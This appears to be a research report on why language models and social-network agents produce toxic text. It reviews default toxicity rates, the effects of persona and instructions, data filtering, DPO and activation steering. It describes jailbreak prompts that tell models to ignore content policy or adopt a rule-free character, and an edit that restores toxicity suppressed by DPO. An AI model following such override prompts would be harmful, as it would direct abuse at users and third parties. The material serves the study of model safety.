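Anthropic also tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which is much closer to the question here. But it counted only refusals, so an answer that helped the user and insulted them in passing would have counted as a success. The refusal rate was zero without a system prompt and 0.34 percent on the website.

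OpenAI reports separate results for hate and harassment. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, gives the share of responses that were not unsafe. That share was 92.6 percent for non-violent hate, 89.1 percent for threatening hate and 80.3 percent for threatening harassment. For o3, an earlier model, the figures were 84.0, 74.6 and 67.2 percent. Taken at face value, o3 failed in about one in three conversations about threatening harassment, which is far more often than its users would have seen.

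The explanation is that OpenAI deliberately picks hard conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version of this benchmark as difficult examples from real use, built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI introduced it because models had nearly perfect scores on the older, easier tests, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without the other safeguards that surround the model in its products. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. That is decent evidence of progress on hard cases, but the benchmark doesn't measure the rate across all conversations.

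Real chat logs don't automatically solve the problem either. To evaluate GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. It selected the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier, so the sample contained the most hostile or otherwise objectionable messages in the collection. To estimate default toxicity from such logs, researchers would have to keep the conversations in which the user was civil.

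A developer could measure the rate fairly easily. OpenAI already does something similar for other kinds of misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI had the model redo 50,319 programming tasks from the company's internal traffic and labelled what the model did. Forty-two of the runs, or 0.083 percent, contained misbehaviour in the more serious grades. A similar test on a random sample of polite chats, with labels for insults and threats, would give a default rate per conversation. The test would need a large sample, because if the rate were one in 100,000, a sample of 50,000 conversations would most likely contain no cases.

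Until someone publishes such a figure, we have to infer it from other tests. In the experiments by Gugg and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early aligned model, gave toxic answers to 3 percent of the toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The GPT-3 base model did so for at least 7.8 percent, but that test used a different task, much shorter outputs and an older version of Perspective. For every model in the table above, non-toxic prompts led to toxic text much less often than toxic ones. If the same holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, its default rate on the benchmark was below 3 percent, and the benchmark's non-toxic prompts are riskier than most of what people type. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old. A default rate well below 1 percent seems likely for current aligned models in ordinary use, but this inference could be wrong for a particular model, language or persona.

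### A low rate across a whole network

Suppose the agents on a social network have a default rate of one toxic comment in a thousand, and that nothing they read ever affects them. At that rate, ten million texts, roughly what Coppolillo and colleagues collected from Chirper.ai, would include

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

toxic ones. Some would stand under hostile posts and some under posts about tomato plants. Anyone who picked one of the agents responsible and went through what it had read in the previous month would probably find some abuse there too, and could easily take it for the cause.

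## What in a prompt makes a model write toxic text?

Models occasionally write toxic text by default, which accounts for some of the abuse on a network of agents, but a different prompt can make the same model write far more. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that GPT-4 produced toxic text for 0.3 percent of harmless prompts, given 25 attempts at each. With a few added sentences encouraging rudeness, it did so for all of them. A prompt's tone, the persona it assigns and the examples it contains can also make a model more toxic. Each of these works within a single context, so the model doesn't have to retain anything from earlier.

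### Tone

Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, measured how the toxicity of a continuation depends on the toxicity of its prompt. GLaM is a base model that Google built in 2021, with 1.2 trillion weights, of which it uses about 8 percent for any one token. They took 10,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, drew 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each, and scored prompts and continuations separately with Perspective. The toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts. They relate this to a common observation that prompts influence language models too strongly, for instance when a model repeats phrases from its prompt.

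They also scored the original human-written endings of the sentences, which became slightly *less* toxic as the prompts became more toxic. Du and colleagues point out that much of this pattern comes from how the benchmark was built. Its toxic sentences usually have their offensive words in only one half, so many of the harmless openings come with toxic endings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people resist a hostile opening better than models do. People also tend to answer toxic news comments with toxic replies.

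*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared toxic and non-toxic prompts on seven open models from 2022 to 2024. It used two sets of about 1,200 prompts that *DecodingTrust* had taken from *RealToxicityPrompts*. One is a random sample of the non-toxic prompts. The other contains prompts that the benchmark marks as "challenging" because they are especially likely to draw toxic text from models.

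Alignment training reduced toxicity on both non-toxic and toxic prompts but left a wide gap between them. The base model Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 20 percent on non-toxic prompts and 99 percent on toxic ones, compared with 3 and 63 percent for its aligned version. For Mistral 7B, the probabilities were 22 and nearly 100 percent, compared with 5 and 79 percent for its aligned version. In relative terms, the prompt's tone affected the aligned models even more than the base models, although the base models' probabilities on toxic prompts could hardly have been higher.

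Base models have near-perfect rates partly because the toxic prompts were selected for their success with earlier base models. The paper's toxicity probability is presumably the usual share of prompts with at least one toxic output. The paper describes it as an average score, which can't be right, because for several models it is higher than the average of the *highest* scores.

The researchers also read a small selection of highly toxic outputs and judged that all of them depended on the prompt. The type of toxicity usually matched the prompt's, with profanity leading to profanity, but the severity varied.

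A more hostile prompt can lead an aligned model to write less toxic text. *DecodingTrust* had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new prompts and kept the 1,200 most toxic from each, with average toxicity scores of 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the original toxic prompts. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-4's toxicity probability fell from 31 percent on the original prompts to 17 and 19 percent on the new ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 32 percent to 7 and 13 percent. The paper suggests that the models may have refused more often. It also concludes that more toxic prompts are generally more likely to provoke toxic text, which doesn't fit these figures well. For an aligned model, toxicity probably rises with the hostility of the prompt up to some point, then falls as the model refuses more often.

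The same experiment narrows the last section's estimate of default toxicity. GPT-3.5 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 1.2 percent of non-toxic prompts. Between 0.05 and 1.2 percent of its individual outputs were therefore toxic, depending on how many of the 25 outputs were toxic for each of those prompts. For GPT-4, the range is 0.01 to 0.3 percent.

### Persona

The best-known study of personas is *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, by Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023). In March 2023, they used the system prompt to instruct ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to speak exactly like a certain person and copy that person's style. They tried 90 personas. Most were historical figures, such as politicians, journalists and athletes, and the rest were common names or bare descriptions such as "a bad person".

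They then gave each persona two tasks. In the main one, a user asked for something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. The researchers sampled five answers to each request and kept the highest Perspective score. In the second task, the model wrote one continuation for each sentence opening from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table shows the average scores.

| Persona | Asked for something bad about a subject | Asked to continue a sentence from the web |
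|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The paper's main result is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic (roughly 0.64 divided by 0.11). In that comparison, the system prompt asks for a terrible person and the user asks for something bad, so the toxicity is unsurprising. The second column better shows what a persona does when the user doesn't ask for anything nasty. There, the dictator personas averaged 0.16, not much above the 0.09 without a persona. The explicitly bad characters still scored far higher, but telling a model to be a terrible person is close to telling it to be rude.

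Part of the effect comes from fewer refusals. When users asked for something toxic, ChatGPT complied only 13 percent of the time without a persona, but 96 percent of the time as "a bad person". (It complied 38 percent of the time as "a normal person", so even a bland persona weakened the refusals.)

Later papers often cite the sixfold figure, among them *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), which studies persona assignment in Chinese models. New measurements of toxicity that isolate the persona seem scarce. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, the study of models that wrote replies in the role of real social-media users, provides one. In one condition, the prompt told the model to answer as a Twitter user and described that user only by a number for political leaning. All six models wrote few toxic replies, even though the threads were about the 2024 US presidential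 election. So a partisan persona without further detail did little to make these newer models toxic.

### Instruction

A direct instruction has a larger effect. The neutral system prompt in *DecodingTrust* was "You are a helpful assistant." The adversarial one added that the model did not need to follow OpenAI's content policy or human morals, and that toxic, rude and disrespectful language was preferred. The user's message repeated most of this before the sentence the model had to continue.

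With these instructions, GPT-3.5's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 1.2 to 99 percent, and GPT-4's from 0.3 to 100 percent. At least 17 percent of GPT-3.5's individual outputs must have been toxic, even if every prompt was equally risky. The GPT-3 base models, which had no system prompt, reached only 26 to 31 percent on the same prompts. Alignment training had made the newer models much less toxic by default, but it had also made them good at following instructions, including these.

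The researchers then compared 33 system prompts of four kinds. Some were simple instructions to be offensive. Others assigned a role, turned the task into a game with points for offensive answers, or asked for a program that contained swear words. Simple instructions worked best on average, but the most effective prompt combined them with the role of Adam, a character who ignores the content policy. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average, probably because it follows instructions more accurately.

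The three most effective prompts all told the model to add swear words. Perspective's toxicity scores depend heavily on swear words, so these prompts may have produced a lot of profanity but less hostility than the scores suggest.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. It compared eleven such models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, with similar aligned models that answer directly. Each model continued the 1,200 challenging prompts under three kinds of system prompt: neutral, encouraging toxicity and forbidding it. The researchers scored only the final answers. The table gives the share of answers that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more for some of the models.

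| Model | Neutral | Toxicity encouraged | Toxicity forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 13% | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28% | 64% | 21% |
| s1.1-7B (reasoning) | 40% | 51% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 8% | 49% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning on | 38% | 80% | 17% |

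The instructions mattered for most of the models, though the effect varied greatly. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, encouraging toxicity raised the share from 38 to 80 percent, and forbidding it lowered the share to 17 percent. Encouragement hardly changed the share for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model not shown in the table, the share fell from 33 to 29 percent.

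Kini and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason tends to weaken its alignment. With a neutral system prompt, nine of the eleven reasoning models were more toxic than the models they were compared with, and two were less toxic. The increase was clearest in the s1.1 models, which developers had trained on written-out examples of reasoning. Their average toxicity score with a neutral prompt was 42 percent, compared with 18 percent for the direct-answer models. The system prompt also had less effect on the 7B s1.1 model. Encouraging toxicity raised its share of toxic answers by 11 points, compared with 36 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and forbidding toxicity made almost no difference. This looks more like a general weakening of the system prompt's influence than a new tendency toward abuse.

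Every prompt in the neutral condition told the model to continue a text from the challenging set, so the scores do not measure default toxicity. Some scores in the adversarial condition are also hard to interpret, because a model that followed the system prompt could get a high score without insulting anyone. One system prompt described a universe in which "kill" means "the" and "idiot" means "a", and another asked for sentences that a new model should learn to avoid.

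Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in both of the 2026 studies, with a toxicity of 3 percent in one and 63 percent in the other, on much the same toxic prompts. Most of the difference is probably the measure. If 3.2 percent of single answers are toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁵ ≈ 56 percent

if every prompt is equally risky. The number of attempts behind the 63 percent is uncertain, but it would make sense if Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu drew 25 outputs per prompt as *DecodingTrust* had done.

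Larger and more recent models may resist hostile instructions better. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested a range of models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Most models had fairly low average toxicity, and open and proprietary models did not differ substantially. But a low average can hide a minority of very toxic answers, because polite refusals bring the average down.

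### Examples and implicit hate

A prompt can also set a pattern without an instruction. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used such prompts to produce a large collection of hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They wanted training material for classifiers, especially examples of hateful text without slurs or swear words, which are hard to collect from the web.

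The researchers first gathered 20 to 50 example sentences for each group and each type of statement. The harmless ones came from news articles and blogs, and the hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They then gave a handful of these sentences to GPT-3, a base model, and let it continue. Given ten neutral sentences about Muslims, for example, GPT-3 often wrote another neutral one, and hateful sentences often led to more hateful ones. The researchers added the best outputs to their examples and repeated the process.

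The final collection has 274,186 statements. About half are hateful, and 98.2 percent of the collection contains no slurs or profanity. People checked a sample and judged 94.5 percent of the supposedly hateful statements in it to be hate speech. So a few examples in the prompt were enough to control both the subject and the hostility of what GPT-3 wrote.

For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers also used a classifier to steer GPT-3 as it wrote. At each step, the software favoured words to which GPT-3 assigned a high probability and which pushed the classifier towards labelling hateful statements as harmless or harmless ones as hateful. Perspective and other widely used classifiers misclassified some of the resulting sentences. A study of agents that relies on these tools could therefore miss this kind of hostility.

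Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, gave 4,000 prompts from *ToxiGen* to each of four aligned models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of the outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They take this as evidence that aligned models still produce toxic text at a considerable rate.

Those prompts are statements about minority groups, some hateful and some neutral, which the model is asked to continue. In one published example, the prompt is a short list of degrading claims about Native Americans, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continues with more of the same. The 34 to 40 percent is therefore the rate of toxic text in response to these prompts, and it doesn't show how often the models insult people in ordinary use. The researchers call the experiment a stress test. On prompts from a different dataset, one of the four models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,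 produced toxic text 9 percent of the time instead of 34.

For hateful prompts alone, the rate may be much higher than 40 percent. If half of the 4,000 prompts were hateful, as in the full collection, and the neutral ones never led to toxic text, then between two-thirds and four-fifths of the hateful prompts did. This estimate is rough because Perspective handles both implicit hate and mentions of minorities poorly.

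The models wrote toxic text even though they could recognise hate. When asked to label 10,000 statements from *ToxiGen*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed none of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of the others. But when it was asked to continue such statements, nearly 40 percent of its outputs were toxic.

### Past tweets as examples

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* describes the experiment closest to an agent on a social network. The researchers took 1,186 people who had argued about the 2024 election on X (formerly Twitter) and had six models reply to posts these people had answered. The models were a smaller and a larger one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The prompt gave only the person's political leaning in one condition, and contained their usernames, profile text and 30 of their past tweets in the other. In both conditions the model saw the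 thread so far and wrote a single reply of up to 100 characters.

About 5 percent of the human replies scored above 0.6 on Perspective. The models' rates were well below that until the prompt included the past tweets, when Google's Gemini and Gemma exceeded the human rate.

Whether the models merely reproduced their users' toxicity or exceeded it depends on the comparison. The researchers also ranked each reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt, by calculating

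percentile = share of the 30 tweets with a toxicity score no higher than the reply's

If a model's replies were as toxic as a random selection of the user's tweets, half of them would rank below the 50th percentile, and only about one in 31 would be more toxic than all 30 tweets in the prompt. Nearly all the models' replies ranked mostly above the 50th percentile, and the larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the tweets they were given. An unusually large number of replies from Google's models ranked at the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as the worst tweet in the prompt.

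These ranks show that the models exaggerated, but not by how much. If all of a user's tweets score between 0.02 and 0.08, a reply that scores 0.1 ranks above all of them, although hardly anyone would call it toxic. People may also be harsher in replies to political posts than in their other tweets, in which case even a faithful imitation would rank high. The comparison with the real replies to the same posts is fairer, and Google's models stand out in it.

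The models exaggerated other traits too. Only about 13 percent of the human tweets contained an emoji, compared with more than 49 percent of Mistral's replies. When DeepSeek played a Republican, about 45 percent of its replies took the Republican side without the tweets, and about 95 percent did with them. The researchers think that models overuse the most striking features of a person's writing. If so, a few striking insults among 30 tweets could be enough to make an agent write toxic replies.

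The tweets alone may not have caused the effect, because the longer prompt also added usernames and profile text, and some profiles may describe a combative personality. The prompt also told the model that the tweets showed its own personality and tone, so they were partly a persona and partly an instruction to imitate. Still, the tweets made up most of the added text, and GPT-3's behaviour in *ToxiGen* shows that examples can have this effect without any profile.

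### When a feed works like a set of examples

When the scaffolding places twenty recent posts in an agent's context, they also serve as examples of how posts in that feed sound. If most of them are hostile, the agent may continue the pattern, much as GPT-3 continued the lists of hateful sentences.

The effect is probably weaker when other accounts wrote the posts and the system prompt tells the agent to be friendly, but none of these studies tested that case. The agent's own earlier comments are closer to the past tweets in the experiment. If the scaffolding puts them back into the context, one rude comment can serve as an example for the next. Replies that tend to be harsher than the examples before them could then make the agent gradually more hostile. The experiment didn't test this either, because it looked only at single replies.

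This makes it easy to mistake the effect of a single prompt for something the agent has learned. If the agent still had twenty hostile posts in its context when it insulted a stranger under the tomato post, those posts alone may explain the insult, whatever else it had read that week.

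## Where does the toxicity come from, and does safety training remove it?

Language models learn to write toxic text from the human writing they train on, and a hostile prompt can only bring out what a model is already able to write. Developers can remove some of the toxic writing before training or correct the model afterwards, and both reduce toxic output. For agents, it matters a great deal whether the correction removes the ability to write toxic text or only makes the model less likely to use it.

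### Toxic text in the training data

Gehman and colleagues scored the eight million documents used to train GPT-2 and found that 4.3 percent, or roughly 340,000, were toxic. OpenAI had collected the documents through links on Reddit and had excluded some offensive communities. But users of r/The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined, had shared at least 40,000 of the documents, and users of r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned, had shared 4,000.

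To show that such text causes toxic output, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues did this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), using a model with 1.4 billion weights. They first trained it on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages in which 0.6 percent of documents are toxic. Then they trained new copies on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective had scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The table shows how often each copy wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a prompt from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

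| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Each stricter filter made the model less toxic, which is good evidence that toxic training text is a cause. But the strictest filter removed more than three-quarters of the documents, and the model still wrote something toxic for 41 percent of the toxic prompts.

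Some of those remaining outputs weren't really toxic. Human raters disagreed with most of the highest scores that Perspective gave to the heavily filtered models, and 30 percent of the strictest version's outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The rest probably came from hostile text that the filter missed and from the tone of the prompts.

### What filtering costs

With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million weights. The filtered model's accuracy on a test of guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

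Filtering also hurt predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

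Remedies applied after training can do the same kind of damage. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them on GPT-2, including PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. PPLM roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning a minority. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting the text.

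Xu and colleagues trace this to biased labels in the data used to train toxicity classifiers, partly because raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Using such a classifier to detoxify a model steers the model away from the dialect and from mentions of minorities. These studies are five years old and used small models, so the side effects may be different today, but the mechanism still applies wherever the classifier is biased.

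The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on data filtered for toxicity generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity and generalised less well to other tasks.

### When toxic training data helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to 25 percent of the total. They then steered each model away from toxicity by shifting its internal state as it generated text.

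The table compares the clean version with the one containing 10 percent 4chan text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen prompts | Clean: *RealToxicityPrompts* | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen prompts | 10% 4chan: *RealToxicityPrompts* | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
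| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one at every strength, but medium and strong steering also damaged it more than the clean one, so it is fairer to compare versions with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have losses of 2.85 and 2.88. Of these two, the 4chan model is far less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

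The result for preference training is more convincing, and this method is closer to what developers do with chatbots. After the same preference training, the 4chan model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen prompts and 13.0 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, while the clean model scored 38.9 and 29.7. Their losses were almost equal.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs the others. More examples make the concept's representation more distinct. The study used one small model and one forum, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. The benefit of adding 4chan text also shrank when it made up more than about 10 percent of the training mix.

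### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The crudest remedy is to forbid the model from producing any word on a list, but a model can write plenty of abuse without swearing. When Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48 to 43 percent.

PPLM did much better in the same experiment, with 17 percent. But it took 14 seconds per output instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only ten continuations per prompt instead of 25, which by itself lowers the figure. Welbl and colleagues report a smaller improvement for their own model, from 44 to 25 percent on non-toxic prompts and from 87 to 76 percent on toxic ones. Generating up to four continuations and returning the first that a classifier labeled clean, or the cleanest if none was, worked better, with 5 and 31 percent.

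DExperts, a method from 2021, instead changes the probability of each next token. It runs two extra copies of the model, an "expert" trained further on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained further on toxic ones. The new probabilities are proportional to

*p*(base) × (*p*(expert) / *p*(anti-expert))^α

where α sets the strength. Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.2 and a neutral word 0.3. The expert gives them 0.05 and 0.3, and the anti-expert 0.4 and 0.2. With α = 1.5, the insult's weight is 0.2 × 0.125^1.5, or about 0.009, and the neutral word's is 0.3 × 1.5^1.5, or about 0.55. The neutral word was one and a half times as likely as the insult and is now about 62 times as likely.

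In their 2026 replication, Surana and colleagues found that DExperts reduced GPT-2's toxic continuations on *RealToxicityPrompts* from 4.2 percent to none. On ToxiGen prompts, which contain mostly implicit hate, 1.5 percent of the outputs were still toxic. They conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate, which is plausible because the anti-expert learned from mostly explicit abuse. However, they don't give a rate for plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Perspective may also have missed some implicit hate.

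DExperts also took about ten times as long, 2.0 seconds per output instead of 0.2. On ToxiGen prompts it took 3.2 seconds, but the limit there was thirty tokens per output instead of twenty, which would account for most of the increase. Surana and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of the prompts. They measured safety and speed but not text quality, although they had lowered α because early outputs were repetitive.

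None of these methods removes anything from the model, so the original probabilities return if an operator switches off the filter or the two extra copies.

### Remedies that change the weights

Developers can also continue training a model on clean text to try to weaken what it learned from toxic text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using non-toxic web documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 48 to 23 percent, and the share of toxic prompts that did so fell from 88 to 59 percent. Xu and colleagues compared four remedies, and this was the only one whose output crowdworkers didn't find less fluent than plain GPT-2's.

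Preference training uses comparisons instead. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. Let π be the probability of an answer under the model in training and π₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

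where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for losing the ability to write the rejected answer.

Zhang and colleagues had four aligned models create their own preference pairs by flagging their toxic outputs and rewriting them. After DPO on these pairs, the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen prompts fell from 34–40 percent to 8–22 percent. Scores on a test of general knowledge did not suffer. Output perplexity more than doubled for two of the models but stayed below 5, which the researchers consider good quality.

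### Editing the internal state

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Researchers can look for a direction in the space of these numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shift the numbers away from the toxic end. Li and colleagues steered Olmo this way.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, found such directions with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the model profanity and slurs, noted which features became active, and subtracted those features while the model wrote. On the "challenging" prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the strongest steering brought GPT-2 small close to zero toxicity but made almost all of its text incoherent, so the low score means little. Google's Gemma-2-2B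 mostly stayed as fluent as before while its average toxicity fell to 0.11, lower than with any of five other methods, including DPO.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. It selects heads by estimating the probability that toxicity would occur with a given signal from the head and would not occur without it. It then shifts their output towards harmless paraphrases, using examples similar to the current text. This reduced toxicity by up to 5.34 percent more than earlier methods while keeping the text fluent.

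*CausalDetox* also includes a form of fine-tuning meant to unlearn toxicity permanently. But it trains the selected heads to better indicate whether a text is toxic, which concentrates the concept in a few places where later steering can reach it. That may well make steering more precise, but it doesn't delete the concept.

### What DPO changes inside a model

A model has lost the capacity for toxic text only if it would need new training on such text to produce it again. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined whether DPO removes this capacity from GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million weights.

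They first looked for the parts of the model that promote toxic words. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a block whose output is a sum

*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + … , with *mᵢ* = σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ)

Here **x** is the model's current internal state and σ is a fixed function, different from the σ in DPO. When **x** matches **k**ᵢ, *mᵢ* is large and the model adds the vector **v**ᵢ to its state, which makes certain words more likely. The **k**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ are part of the weights, while the *mᵢ* depend on the text.

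Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal state to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, then found the vectors **v**ᵢ that most closely matched the classifier's toxic direction. One promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting just the swear-word vector while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so that vector contributed to toxic output.

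Next, they created about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences and applied DPO. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose slightly. They compared the weights before and after and found that every part of the model was almost identical, including the toxic vectors. But the text now activated those vectors less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted **x** so that it mostly no longer matched the triggers.

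To test this explanation, the researchers made a small edit to the trained model that made the triggers easier to hit. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity stayed the same. The edit gave the model no toxic text to learn from, so the model must still have had the capacity to produce it after DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Then, in each original model, they set only the toxic neurons (the *mᵢ* that belong to toxic vectors) to their post-DPO values. If DPO reduced toxicity only by making these neurons less active, this change should have reduced it as much as DPO did.

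It achieved 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 percent in Mistral and about 3 percent in the other two models. The rest of DPO's effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, which left a small net reduction. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity pointed away from toxic words and became more active.

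Yang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about how DPO suppresses toxicity, but they also found that it barely changed the vectors, and they call the harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked". To check their explanation, they imitated DPO without any training by changing the activity of 55 percent of the neurons by only 1 percent. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but made them somewhat worse at reproducing Wikipedia text. Yang and colleagues infer that small disturbances could also bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues reversed the training in GPT-2, but for the larger models this remains an inference.

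Both studies applied DPO to base models, whereas developers train commercial chatbots for longer and with several methods. Some methods might remove more toxicity than DPO does. Surana and colleagues describe one called DINM, which directly edits the parameters linked to toxicity. Its developers report that it reduces the toxicity of those parameters more than DPO or ordinary fine-tuning does.

### What remains in aligned models

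For aligned models, behaviour gives more direct evidence than the study of neurons. *DecodingTrust* found that a hostile system prompt was enough to make GPT-4 write toxic text in response to harmless prompts. The model's weights had not changed, so safety training cannot have removed its capacity to write such text and had only made it unlikely to do so under a neutral system prompt.

Completely removing a model's capacity for toxic language may not be desirable. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise slurs, and a novelist may want help with an unpleasant character. Goyal and colleagues argue that a remedy should stop toxic output but leave knowledge of toxic language intact. When they asked a steered version of Gemma why racial slurs are harmful, it answered much as the ordinary version did, except that it garbled or censored some words.

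Suppression holds up better in some models than in others. Li and colleagues attacked their models with prompts that an algorithm had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both the clean model and the one trained with 10 percent 4chan text. With strong steering, they succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the other. The practical difference between two safety-trained models may therefore be how hostile a context has to be before they turn abusive.

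An agent that has been civil for a month can insult someone in a hostile thread without having learned anything from it. Its model could have written the same insult on the first day, but earlier contexts made it unlikely.

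## What would show that an agent has absorbed toxicity?

Absorbed toxicity, a lasting effect of toxic text read earlier, is harder to show than toxicity itself, because a hostile context can make even an unchanged agent abusive. An exact definition compares two histories of the same agent. Let *x* be a neutral post by a stranger, such as a question about tomato plants. Then

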